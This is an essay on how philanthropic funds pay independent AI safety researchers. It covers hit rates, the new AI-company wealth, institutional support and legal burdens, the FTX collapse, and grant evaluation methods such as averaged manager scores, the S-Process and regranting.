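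Venture capital provides a rough comparison. According to *High risk high reward philanthropy*, the big wins of the best venture funds returned about 70 times the original investment, and those of average funds about 20 times. A grant portfolio whose wins return 20 times their cost breaks even if one grant in 20 succeeds, and one whose wins return 70 times their cost breaks even if one in 70 does. If only one in 200 succeeds, breaking even requires wins nearly three times as large as the best funds' big wins. The article acknowledges that it assumes philanthropy is similar to venture capital.

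The answer also depends on what happens to the other 49 grants. If each does half as much good as its cost, the one success needs to be worth only about $1.1 million. If one does $1 million worth of harm and the rest do nothing, the success needs to be worth $3.15 million. Administrative costs matter much less, since spending 5% of donations on them raises the required value from $2.15 million to about $2.26 million.

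Even one success tells a new fund little about its success rate. The chance of exactly one success in 50 grants is 37% if the true rate is one in 50 and 20% if it is one in 200. That result favours the higher rate by less than two to one, yet at the lower rate each success would have to be worth four times as much to justify the grants. After 20 grants and no successes, the fund can't even be confident that its rate is below one in 10.

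A record of 820 grants could separate these rates fairly well, if evaluators agreed on what counts as a success and the grants were similar enough to pool. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* already proposed a study to count successes in hits-based giving generally, and came with an offer of $1,500 to carry it out.

### Individuals or early projects?

A grant to a five-person nonprofit that started last month can provide money quickly, test the team cheaply and help meet the need for more organisations. These are weak reasons to fund a researcher who has spent ten years alone on one theory, because the researcher's ability is already on record and they have no plans to hire. The case for another year's stipend rests on the claim that no institution would host the theory, and perhaps on some saving in overheads.

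Manifund argues for funding early. It writes that the first donation to MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, was worth orders of magnitude more than a marginal donation today. It also estimates a return on its regrantors' money of 53 times for Timaeus, compared with about ten times for Apollo Research, which already had eight staff and $2 million from other funders. Two successes that Manifund picked afterwards can't establish a rule, and both grants went to groups, so they provide no evidence about paying people to work alone.

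A funder's reason for paying individuals affects which grants it should renew. If it mainly wants to support people before others do, it should stop paying most grantees after a year or so, once larger funders or employers can judge them. A funder that mainly wants research no institution hosts should expect to pay the same few people for a long time, because a good theory may take many years and still not interest an employer.

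### The effect of new money

AI companies now pay for fellowships for people outside their staff, and other funders run large programmes. Someone whose topic suits these programmes would often have found support anyway, so a small fund that pays them first may gain the field only a few weeks of work. The case for small grants is stronger where companies don't want to pay or where their money would be a problem. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that METR, which evaluates AI models, can't accept money from the OpenAI Foundation. An independent researcher who investigates AI companies would have similar reasons to refuse it.

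Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its promise to match them at about $144 billion, based on the 23 November closing price. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable. The co-founders haven't decided who will receive the money, and the charitable fund hasn't published a timetable for spending.

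Little of this money can reach researchers yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (KSL) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, so the money could sit for years.

Forecasts of how much new AI wealth will eventually be donated each year differ by about a factor of ten. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Ransohoff estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, and assumed they would pay out 10%, or $37 billion, a year. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that during two earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year.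 At that rate, the same $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. Even the lower figure is more than eleven times what Coefficient Giving granted for work on advanced AI in 2025, though global health, animal welfare and other causes will compete for the money.

If the larger forecasts are right, a first grant to a new group becomes more valuable, because other funders will be able to pay for its growth. Another stipend for mainstream research would matter less, since someone else would probably have paid it. Fundraising success would also become a worse sign of quality. Ransohoff argues that donors won't spend the money unless they find enough compelling projects, a claim that *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* disputes. If donors spend it regardless, weak groups will raise large sums too, and Manifund's method will overrate their first funders.

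If the money comes late or falls short, people who left jobs to start something may have no funding for their second year. Nonprofits that had counted on promised grants from FTX's founders had this problem in 2022. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives reasons to think Anthropic's money is safer. The company has a real product and real revenue, and nobody could claw back donations from legitimately earned shares even if the industry collapsed. But even if researchers can keep the money they have already received, they aren't guaranteed another grant.

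## What is lost when there is no institution?

At an institution, a supervisor notices when a researcher's project stalls, colleagues read drafts, and next month's salary doesn't depend on a new application. A grant replaces the salary, but the researcher has to arrange the rest. Marius Hobbhahn enjoyed doing independent research alongside his PhD, before he founded Apollo Research, but he thinks results vary enormously, with some people doing very well on their own and others getting almost nothing done.

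### Working without a supervisor

Hobbhahn has described how he thinks a typical independent project goes. Someone has a plausible idea and gets a grant. They make some progress, hit an obstacle and shrink the project to get around it. The smaller version is still too ambitious, so they narrow it to one question, and then the money runs out. They publish something unfinished, get a few encouraging comments, feel dissatisfied and move on.

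A good PhD supervisor would probably tell a student early on that a project was too big, but an independent researcher has to find someone who will. Hobbhahn advises writing a plan of two or three pages, showing it to a more senior researcher before starting, and committing to publish the result even if nothing worked. When a mentored programme covers the same topic, he thinks joining it is almost certainly better than working alone.

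He also sees an apparent paradox in independent research, because people who can design and carry out a good research agenda can usually get a job, and others will probably do weak research on their own. He thinks working alone still makes sense for a student or someone between jobs who wants to spend a few months learning or trying out the work, and for a researcher such as Wentworth, whose agenda no existing group will host. Even then, he expects the researcher to start mentoring others before long, because an agenda good enough to fund is probably worth more than one person's time.

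Soon after founding Apollo, Hobbhahn argued that independent research was only a stopgap and that the field needed more organisations. People with families or established careers rarely accept the risk of living on grants. He has found women more reluctant than men, though he calls this anecdotal. Many people also work better in a team. He guessed that the field had two to twenty times as many capable candidates as places for them. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the higher one includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

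As a remedy, he proposed that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. At $100,000 each, a group of five would cost $500,000, about as much as 12 average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought the money would be well spent even if more than half the groups failed, because most of their members couldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety.

Hobbhahn warned readers that he was biased, since he had just started an organisation. His range is a guess, based on Apollo's applicants and on the people he saw other groups turn away. But if even the low end is right, the alternative to a stipend for many independent researchers is ordinary software work, not a research job. A funder who refuses to pay them because they would do better in a team may get no research from them.

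### Richard Möhn's four years

Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is an unusually frank account of trying independent research and giving up. Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. From 2016 he ran experiments as a research student, then supported himself with part-time work while he tried to get a job in the field. Ought, a research organisation, turned him down. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. At the $5,000 a month Möhn had settled on, this came to about $45,000, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. He later applied to that fund and one other, and both rejected him.

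He thinks his results weren't clearly good enough for Christiano to keep paying, and that he hadn't got to know anyone who could persuade the fund managers of his potential. He lived far from other alignment researchers and didn't want to move, for family reasons. He missed the best summer schools and conferences. A training camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't raise the money to support himself from March to May. He also admits that he dawdled a lot, and got this under control just as the funding ended.

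Möhn tried to build some of what a workplace would have given him. He organised a remote writing group for alignment researchers and kept a calendar of events so he would stop missing them. It was harder to replace someone experienced who could tell him what to work on. In March 2020 he thought his biggest strategic mistake had been aiming for results and a job from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. By December he thought that doing projects might have been fine, but that he should have kept to one area, perhaps programming languages, which already interested him. If he couldn't settle the question with hindsight, he had little chance of getting it right alone at the time.

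An institution wouldn't have solved all of Möhn's problems. He preferred developing software, where he could tell whether something worked, to research, which left him "full of doubt" about its usefulness. Ought had also declined to hire him, so without Christiano's money he would probably have done less research rather than the same research with better supervision. A later comment under the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* suggests that he now works at Ashgro, which sponsors projects in the field. If so, those nine months may have had some value that his research output doesn't reflect.

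### Who is freer to change course?

Wentworth values independence because nobody tells him when to drop a problem. Some salaried researchers think they have more of that freedom than grantees do. In a public Q&A in December 2019, someone asked the staff of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that then spent 80% of its time on animal welfare, when a funder should pay a researcher directly rather than through an organisation like theirs.

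One researcher replied that a grant would tie them to a topic and a deadline. In their job they could drop a question that proved harder than expected, or turn the project into something else. They said this happened often, because the best direction only became clear once they had started. A colleague could always count on good comments from at least half a dozen people, and thought this more than made up for some loss of independence. Another said they probably wouldn't be a researcher without an organisation, because of the administration, the insecurity and the effect on their well-being.

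These people had all chosen to work for an organisation, and the first was describing grants as they imagined them. A funder can give a grantee the same freedom by writing it into the agreement, as the questioner suggested. But when the money runs out, the grantee has to convince a new funder that dropping the project was sensible, and that funder may see only that the promised paper doesn't exist. An employee's manager has watched the project fail and knows whether dropping it was sensible.

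### Organisations can steer people badly too

The usual reply is that AI companies turn safety researchers into ordinary developers. One participant in an online debate about funding individuals accepted that many people who work alone achieve nothing and that organisations get more reliable work out of people, but thought much of that work does more harm than good. Their example was a promising researcher who had joined an AI company and was now writing a document to persuade colleagues which research mattered, instead of doing that research.

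The same person thought that most of the best work came from independent researchers and very small organisations. However, their examples of very small organisations were teams of three or four, whose members can point out each other's mistakes. The claim therefore supports small groups at least as much as it supports people working alone.

There is more direct evidence that companies influence what their staff study. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, 2025) cites a former OpenAI employee who said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and mostly objected to how a result would look rather than whether it was correct. According to the employee, researchers who expected trouble avoided certain projects from the start. This is one anonymous source at one company, but an independent researcher doesn't need a communications department's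 permission to publish.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay, argues that selection, including through short grants and training programmes, favours people who work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. In its example, a newcomer called Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why the problem is hard and correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. What she has learned is valuable, but it will look unimpressive in her next application. An independent researcher who applies for money every six months has to worry about this more often than someone with a permanent job.

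### What one person can run

Computing power limits independent researchers more than it used to. According to Transformer, less than ten years ago a handful of GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, was enough to train a language model. By 2025, training one of the most advanced models took more than 100,000 of them. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU per hour, renting 100,000 GPUs for one hour would cost $250,000, nearly six times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

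Many useful experiments need far less. At the same assumed price, eight GPUs for 30 days would cost $14,400, about a third of an average grant. At two bytes per parameter, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes and just fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. One person can study what happens inside a model of this size, or retrain part of it to see whether a test for deception still works. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 such GPUs, even at one byte per parameter. That would cost about $780 a day, so a researcher could afford a few weeks with it but not half a year.

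Anyone can pay to send questions to the leading companies' closed models after release and analyse the answers, which is enough for many studies of how the models behave. But outsiders can't examine a model's internal workings or test it before release unless the company agrees. A stipend can't buy that access, although computing credits like those from Thinking Machines Lab make work on open models cheaper. Mathematical theory doesn't require such access, which helps explain why people like Wentworth and Kosoy could work for years on grants alone.

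Most institutions don't give researchers special access to closed models either. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the newest models. According to the article, access varies within the companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. A researcher who leaves a university for a grant may lose a shared computing cluster, but usually not special access to models.

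### Fewer critical readers

Many people in AI safety, including Wentworth, publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. They have good reasons to avoid journals and conferences. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is half of a six-month grant. A forum post can start a detailed discussion much sooner. Overworked reviewers also increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviewing.

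But the people who comment on a forum tend to share the author's assumptions. According to Celia Ford's Transformer article, academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how models compute their answers, keep reinventing old methods because they pay too little attention to academic venues. Ford also describes a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming AI systems with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The paper raises the concern that a close-knit group of researchers who already fear rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, much as the ape researchers did with their animals.

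Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tend to give him three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they want to reach already works with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy. A university lab can at least help with the second of these. Most machine-learning conferences accept papers from people with no affiliation, so independent researchers can get outside reviews if they learn the format and have the time.

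Ford's article relies on interviews and examples, and doesn't measure whether forum posts contain more errors than reviewed papers. Much of her criticism concerns companies and nonprofits, so working at an AI safety organization doesn't prevent insularity. But the risk is greater for someone who works alone, because a few colleagues usually read an employee's draft before it is published. An independent researcher's readers may also decide whether to fund them, since people such as Habryka have helped to run both LessWrong and a fund. Grantees therefore have some reason not to question the views of the forum's leading figures, even if those figures would welcome the criticism.

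### Legal work

When a funder pays a university, the university's staff handle employment law, payroll tax and much of the reporting. When it pays a person directly, the funder and the grantee have to do this work themselves. In the US, a private foundation owes a 20% tax on a grant to an individual for travel, study or a similar purpose, unless the Internal Revenue Service has approved its selection procedure in advance. The foundation also has to choose people on an objective basis, collect regular reports and investigate any sign of misuse. A public charity doesn't need that approval, but it must be able to show that the payment served a charitable purpose and didn't merely benefit the recipient.

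Donor-advised funds, which some Anthropic employees plan to use, can't pay individuals without a tax penalty. According to Manifund, an independent researcher has to arrange fiscal sponsorship before receiving money from such a fund. The sponsor checks that the work is charitable, passes on the money and often keeps 5% to 10% as a fee.

Manifund handles the administrative work for its regrantors, including grant agreements and bank transfers. It has an interest in stressing how tedious this is, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also found it tedious when he ran a grants programme himself in 2021. He concluded that "sending money is terrible" and had Manifund pay the grantees in later rounds.

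Grantees have their own paperwork. A stipend may count as self-employment income, depending on the country and sometimes on the wording of the agreement, and nobody deducts tax from it in advance. Möhn had to pay his own social insurance and take time off to do his accounts. Visas can be a bigger problem. The main US visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, requires a petition from an employer, and a fund that pays a stipend normally isn't the grantee's employer. Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job, but most applicants need an endorsement from an approved body, which is hard to get without a track record. A newcomer may therefore have the money to do research but no right to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field works.

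These difficulties can change which grants a fund makes. The legally risky grants that Parikh had most wanted to make included grants to individuals, businesses, and projects close to policy and advocacy. Over time he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit what the Centre for Effective Altruism could easily handle.

This is a serious drawback for a fund meant to find unusual people. The Long-Term Future Fund's records don't include grants that a manager decided not to pursue, so they can't show how often it happened. But Parikh says that most of what the fund paid for caused no difficulty, and he considers the charity's caution reasonable. EA Funds is working on smoother procedures for the new fund.

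### The cost of many small grants

Some of the work on a grant takes about as long for $10,000 as for $1 million. Someone has to confirm the recipient's identity, prepare an agreement, send the money and file the records. The table uses an illustrative cost of $2,000 per grant for this work.

| Grant | Roughly equivalent to | Share that $2,000 represents |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | The median grant in Manifund's latest regranting cycle | 33% |
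| $43,000 | The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant | 4.7% |
| $250,000 | A year's budget for a very small organisation | 0.8% |

If a grant costs $2,000 to administer, administering the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants would have cost $1.64 million. If the fund had given away the same $35 million in 140 grants of $250,000, administration would have cost $280,000. The $1.36 million difference would pay for about 32 more grants of the fund's actual average size, about $43,000.

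That overstates the saving, because some of the cost moves from the funder to the organisation, which has to spend part of its $250,000 on payroll and accounts. A funder could also save money by giving a trusted researcher one two-year grant instead of four six-month ones, which would cut the assumed cost from $8,000 to $2,000, but it would then have fewer chances to stop paying if the work went badly.

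### When the funder disappears

An independent researcher may have only one grant at a time, and in 2022 a large source of such grants, the FTX Future Fund, disappeared within days. FTX's founders financed the fund, which had opened that February. It aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). By June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments. These averaged about $500,000, so many were much larger than one person's stipend.

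The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX collapsed. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they apologised and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Grantees couldn't easily turn to other funders, because these had lost money too. Fortune reported that the fund had given $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. At about the same time, the Long-Term Future Fund was making its grants harder to get.

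PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who had to leave his PhD at Cambridge when his FTX money fell through. Cambridge wasn't paying him, so his place there gave him little protection. News reports concentrated on academics like him, and there is much less information about grantees who had no affiliation.

Even people who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, its lawyers can try to recover payments from the previous two years, a period that covered every grant the Future Fund had made in its nine months. Howcroft found some researchers trying to return grants before anyone ordered them to. In 2024 Molly, from Open Philanthropy's legal team, summarised an official report on the bankruptcy. FTX's lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest.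 They had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, and had decided that the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing. But Molly knew of many people and groups with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment.

When GiveWell, a charity evaluator, faced such a demand, it was able to pay a settlement from its unrestricted funds. It had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another nonprofit and passed it on to charities. In May 2024 it settled for $625,000, and the settlement protected those charities from any claim. The same share of a $40,000 stipend would be about $16,700. An independent researcher who had already spent the stipend on rent and food would have had to pay that from savings, and perhaps pay a lawyer as well.

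The deadline for US claims passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. Most grantees who had neither been sued by then nor agreed to extend the deadline could stop worrying. One in New Zealand thought there was still a slight risk, because the limit there is six years. Another, whose grant had probably been too small for the lawyers to pursue, gave the whole amount to charity.

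## How do funders judge research that has barely begun?

A small fund usually has to judge an applicant from a form, some references and perhaps one conversation, while an employer can watch a new researcher work for months before deciding whether to keep them. The applicant may never have worked on AI safety before. If the research is meant to prevent a catastrophe ten years from now, nobody will know for ten years whether it helped, and even then researchers would probably disagree about which work made the difference.

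### No agreed measure of progress

John Wentworth explains the problem by comparing alignment with cancer research. He argues that a lot of cancer research may be useless, but clinical trials eventually show whether a treatment works, so some good ideas succeed even when governments spend the money badly. Alignment, he says, has no equally good "ground-truth signal". He expects that a large increase in funding would attract people whose projects have little to do with the real problem. They would soon outnumber everyone else, and their opinions would determine which work won praise and, later, grants. Good research might still happen, but newcomers and funders would struggle to find it.

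Wentworth argued against large-scale government funding, and he thought the private funders of the time understood alignment well enough to do better. Some people who replied doubted this. One said that AI safety grantmakers mostly go by superficial signs and rarely examine technical details, so distributing the money more evenly might not be much worse. Another asked why private funders would be better than governments at telling good alignment research from bad, a question that anyone who defends small grants also needs to answer.

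Others pointed out that some safety research gives quick feedback. If a researcher claims to have found the part of a language model that stores a certain fact, they can change that part and see whether the model's answers change. Machine learning also still makes progress despite being a huge field with a lot of public money, perhaps because its top conferences reject about three-quarters of the papers they receive. Wentworth agrees that experiments like changing part of a model can be useful. But he thinks the most dangerous failures are the ones nobody sees coming, and that feedback is worst for these. If he is right, a funder who insisted on measurable results would neglect the most important work.

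Alignment research is harder to judge than pure mathematics, where other mathematicians can check a proof. An alignment paper can contain a valid proof about an idealised agent that has no bearing on the AI systems companies build. France has produced many leading mathematicians by giving people secure public jobs, but that record may be a poor guide to funding alignment research.

Some types of research are harder for a small fund to judge than others. The fund can judge a six-month experiment partly by whether it answered its question, although someone still has to decide whether the question was worth asking. For a new theory of agents, the fund has little evidence beyond the researcher's reasoning and reputation.

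### An application to the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak, without evaluating them in full (desk rejection). Each remaining application went to a lead manager, who read it closely and often interviewed the applicant or asked them questions. The manager might also read the applicant's earlier work, contact references or consult an outside expert.

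The lead manager then scored the application from -5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The Long-Term Future Fund approved the application if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that. A score of 0 meant no impact, so the managers turned down a lot of work they expected to do some good. At the ARM Fund, a related fund from the same team, approved grants also go through a check on matters such as charity law. Almost all pass, according to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*.

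Because the scores are averaged, one enthusiastic manager can get a grant approved as long as the others don't object much. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 average 2.67, which would have passed the 2.5 threshold even though two of the three scores were below it. A single strong objection can also block a project that the other managers favor, since 5, 5 and -3 average 2.33. In a 2020 Q&A with the Long-Term Future Fund, Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, called the method close to optimal, though he thought the threshold could perhaps be a bit lower.

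The managers sometimes trusted a person more than the research. According to Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Alexander Turner's work, but considered the grants to him among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had found more of interest than Habryka expected in an approach Habryka thought would lead nowhere. Habryka considered it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict. He supported Vanessa Kosoy because she had good references and her comments in other discussions showed a deep understanding of alignment, although he had read little of her central theory and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply.

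Newcomers can't offer that kind of evidence. Asya Bergal said in the Q&A that she assessed people with technical PhDs from other fields by talking to them and checking how impressive their work was by their field's standards, what their references thought, and whether the proposal made sense. She set a lower bar for a smart person who wanted to try out AI safety than for a research proposal from someone she already knew, because funding the newcomer might lead to a lifetime of good research.

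Apart from obvious misfits, Bergal mostly rejected projects because she thought they wouldn't matter enough for the long-term future even if they went well. Some applicants proposed work that didn't address a problem's real bottleneck, or chose a method that she thought wouldn't answer their question. Less often, she doubted that the applicant could carry out the plan. Her colleague Adam Gleave started by assuming that most projects won't improve the long-term future, and needed significant evidence to change his mind. He admitted that this assumption is hard to test, because the fund would need to know how the projects it didn't fund would have turned out with its money.

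The managers rarely calculated a grant's cost-effectiveness explicitly. One guessed in 2023 that they did so for 5% to 20% of grants. Another usually compared an application with a grant that was only just worth making. If that grant cost $20,000 and the new applicant asked for $60,000, the manager would consider whether three more grants like the first would do more good. This is much easier than estimating how much a project would reduce the risk of extinction. But if the manager overrates the $20,000 grant, they will reject applications they should accept.

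The fund also did not make formal forecasts of how its grants would turn out. Habryka had tried this at LessWrong, where a useful set of forecasts took him at least five to ten hours, and he thought five managers would struggle to agree on the wording. At five hours per grant, forecasts for the 327 grants of 2022–23 would have taken 1,635 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Vollmer suggested the quicker method of predicting whether a trusted outsider would rate the grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later.

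The scores can't fully replace forecasts. The Long-Term Future Fund says its managers scored precisely only near the funding threshold, because they mainly wanted to know whether a grant would pass. They had little reason to think hard about whether an obviously good application deserved 3.5 or 4.5. If the highest-scoring grants turn out no better than the rest, that is therefore only weak evidence about the managers' judgement.

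The table shows how much harder it became to get a grant. The figures for the first period come from Bergal and colleagues, and those for the second come from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which reports that the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications. The desk-rejection shares follow from the acceptance rates.

| Period | Desk-rejected | Accepted, out of all applications | Accepted, out of those fully evaluated |
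|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | About 25% | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | About 19% | 19.3% | 23.7% |

The overall acceptance rate fell by almost half, even though the managers desk-rejected a smaller share of applications. The higher threshold must explain part of the fall, though weaker applications may have contributed too. Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, gave the example of a recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research, has some evidence of interest and ability but nothing exceptional, and proposes a project that the managers don't find compelling. He thought the median application like this would have scored just above the threshold of early 2022 and a bit below the higher one in place by December.

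### What tips a borderline case

In August 2023 the managers published fictional applications that combined real ones, grouped by how much the fund would need to raise to afford them. Two of them cost about the same. One was $75,000 for someone with a recent master's degree in machine learning to spend nine months working on safety evaluations with a senior researcher. The other was $85,000 for someone with a PhD in computer science to spend a year moving into agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

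The master's graduate would get the grant at a threshold of 2.5, whereas the fund would have to lower its threshold to 2.0 to support the applicant with the PhD, even though the PhD holder costs about $7,100 a month, compared with $8,300 for the master's graduate. The PhD holder ranked lower because the fund had already paid them to learn about machine-learning safety, without substantial results, and they now wanted to change topic. The master's graduate would have a senior collaborator who could spot mistakes, and whose willingness to take part is itself a recommendation.

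A disappointing first grant can therefore count for more than a PhD. That seems reasonable if the grantee wasted the time, but less so if they spent it finding out that the topic didn't suit them. The cases are fictional, so they can't prove which difference mattered most. The managers also left out most of what they would know in a real case about how well each person suited the project, which they say strongly affects their decisions.

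Funders also consider price. A later list of borderline cases from the Long-Term Future Fund includes $6,000 for someone with a full-time job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs. Paying someone a salary to do the same work full-time for six months might cost ten times as much, so the project would have to be far more promising. The fund's managers fairly often offered less than an applicant had asked for. But some applicants had other options, and a 20% cut often made the grant unattractive to them.

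Zhang also described what would change his mind about the recent graduate. More signs of dedication, a better record in relevant areas or exceptional talent would help. Evidence of dishonesty or reckless independent action would count against the applicant, as would rumours too minor for a formal investigation. A fund that spends a few hours on each person probably can't ignore such warnings. But applicants can't answer a rumour they haven't heard, and they won't learn of it from a fund that rejects them without giving reasons.

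Support from a mentor wasn't always enough. Zhang mentions people whose well-known mentors were excited about a project, but the managers and some of their advisers weren't. The mentor knows the applicant and the topic better, but may also want free help with their own agenda.

### How the S-Process combines opinions

The S-Process is meant for funders who want to use several people's judgement without making them agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes a version with six evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. The main steps are:

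1. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each project, at every level of funding. For example, they might value the first $40,000 highly because it pays for six months of work, and the next $40,000 much less.
2. A program simulates what would happen if each evaluator had money to spend. It goes round the evaluators in turn and gives some of each person's money to whichever project they now think needs it most.
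3. The evaluators look at the results, vote on what to discuss, argue about it and revise their estimates.
4. Each funder ranks the evaluators in a similar way. A funder might give the first $500,000 to Alice's choices, then divide the next $500,000 between Alice's and Bob's.
5. The program works out how much each project would get. In the 2023 round, the funders could still adjust the amounts at the end.

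Suppose an evaluator has $80,000 to direct and likes two projects. They think the first $40,000 for either project would do a lot of good, but a second $40,000 would do much less, so the program gives each project $40,000. A simple ranking would show which project the evaluator preferred, but not how much to give it before funding the other.

At Lightcone Commons, funders who support the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one funder is giving away $3 million and another $1 million, and both back a $40,000 project, the first pays $30,000 and the second $10,000. If the first wants the project to get $100,000, it pays the remaining $60,000 alone. Without this rule, each funder has a reason to wait for the other to pay, and an applicant both admire could get nothing.

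The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. It favours them more than averaging scores would, because a sceptic can decline to support a project but can't reduce what others want to give it. The sceptic can try to change the others' minds or publicly disown the grant, though nobody disowned one in the 2023 round.

This system suits unusual research, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring progress. The estimates look precise but are guesses. The funder also has to decide whose guesses to trust, and must wait years for good evidence about who was right. Lightcone Commons suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators spend about ten hours reading their work and watching their debates. That is probably enough to notice poor reasoning, but not to tell which of two thoughtful people is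 better at judging research.

### One person's judgement

Regranting goes further still, because whoever provides the budget trusts one person's judgement and doesn't assess each project.

Suppose five experts independently assess an unusual project. Each has a 20% chance of recognising that the project is good if it is, and a 5% chance of liking it by mistake if it is bad.

| | Three of the five must agree | Any one of the five can pay |
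|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good project gets money | 6% | 67% |
| Chance that a bad project gets money | 0.1% | 23% |

Suppose there are 10 good projects and 100 bad ones. The majority rule would fund fewer than one project on average, while letting any one expert fund a project would support about 7 good projects and 23 bad ones. Someone who believes in hits-based giving should much prefer the second result if the bad projects merely waste money, but might not if several of them do serious harm. In practice the difference is smaller than in the table, because experts in a small field tend to share opinions and no regrantor sees every project.

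The case for regranting also depends on who the regrantors are. Parikh and Manifund both favour people who do other work in the field, while the Transformative AI Fund has chosen full-time staff. A part-time expert may notice that someone has already tried an idea, or that a dull-sounding experiment would settle an argument among researchers. A full-time grantmaker has more time to call references, compare applications and reply to people.

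The Long-Term Future Fund's workload shows why time matters. In mid-2023 it had four permanent managers and five guest managers, and received about 90 applications a month. If they rejected a quarter without a full review, each manager had to lead the evaluation of seven or eight a month. At an assumed four hours each, that is 30 hours a month on top of another job. Bergal later wrote that the fund hadn't stayed fast and reliable as it grew from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. One applicant said they had emailed twice in four months without a reply.

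These delays are a good argument for employing someone to run the process, but they don't show that this person should also judge the research. A fund could have full-time staff answer applicants and check facts, and pay specialists for a few hours when a proposal needs them. Lightcone Commons comes close to this. It expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and 20 to 30 hours on each later round, and lets them ignore applications outside their expertise. Specialist knowledge probably matters most for unusual technical proposals. To judge whether a software engineer should get four months to study machine learning, an evaluator may only need to have seen what happened to many similar people.

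### Friends, rejected applicants and good talkers

If everyone who knows an applicant withdraws from the decision, a fund avoids favouritism but loses its best information. Vollmer said in 2020 that the Long-Term Future Fund didn't avoid every grant with a possible conflict of interest, and relied on safeguards to protect the decision. He thought the fund might have handled one earlier case badly, and that in other cases donors had suspected conflicts that didn't exist or that the fund had dealt with properly.

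The money also tends to circulate among the same organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's late-2023 recommendations included $410,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, whose team has helped develop the S-Process software, and $564,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, where Lightcone's head, Habryka, was a manager. Both organisations had good claims to funding, and these ties don't mean that anyone acted improperly. But an outsider would find it hard to name many qualified evaluators with no ties to either.

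Even managers who are careful about funding friends will tend to favour people they have heard of. Habryka said in the Q&A that the managers' wide networks let them quickly get references for applicants with no track record. This helps a newcomer who has impressed somebody the managers know, but does little for someone as isolated as Richard Möhn was. Open applications reduce this problem only if the managers are willing to fund strangers on the strength of their work.

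An applicant whom other funders have turned down poses a different risk. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of five funders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 41% (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 5). This is the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic person in a group acts alone and is often mistaken. Gleave said the fund tried to be cautious for this reason when a grant might do significant harm. He estimated that this affected fewer than 10% of decisions, though more in policy, biosecurity and community building.

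Technically good research can still do harm. The ARM Fund worries most about research that would speed up AI progress and leave less time to prepare for the risks. It is also wary of "safety-washing", which means making a dangerous AI system look safer than it is.

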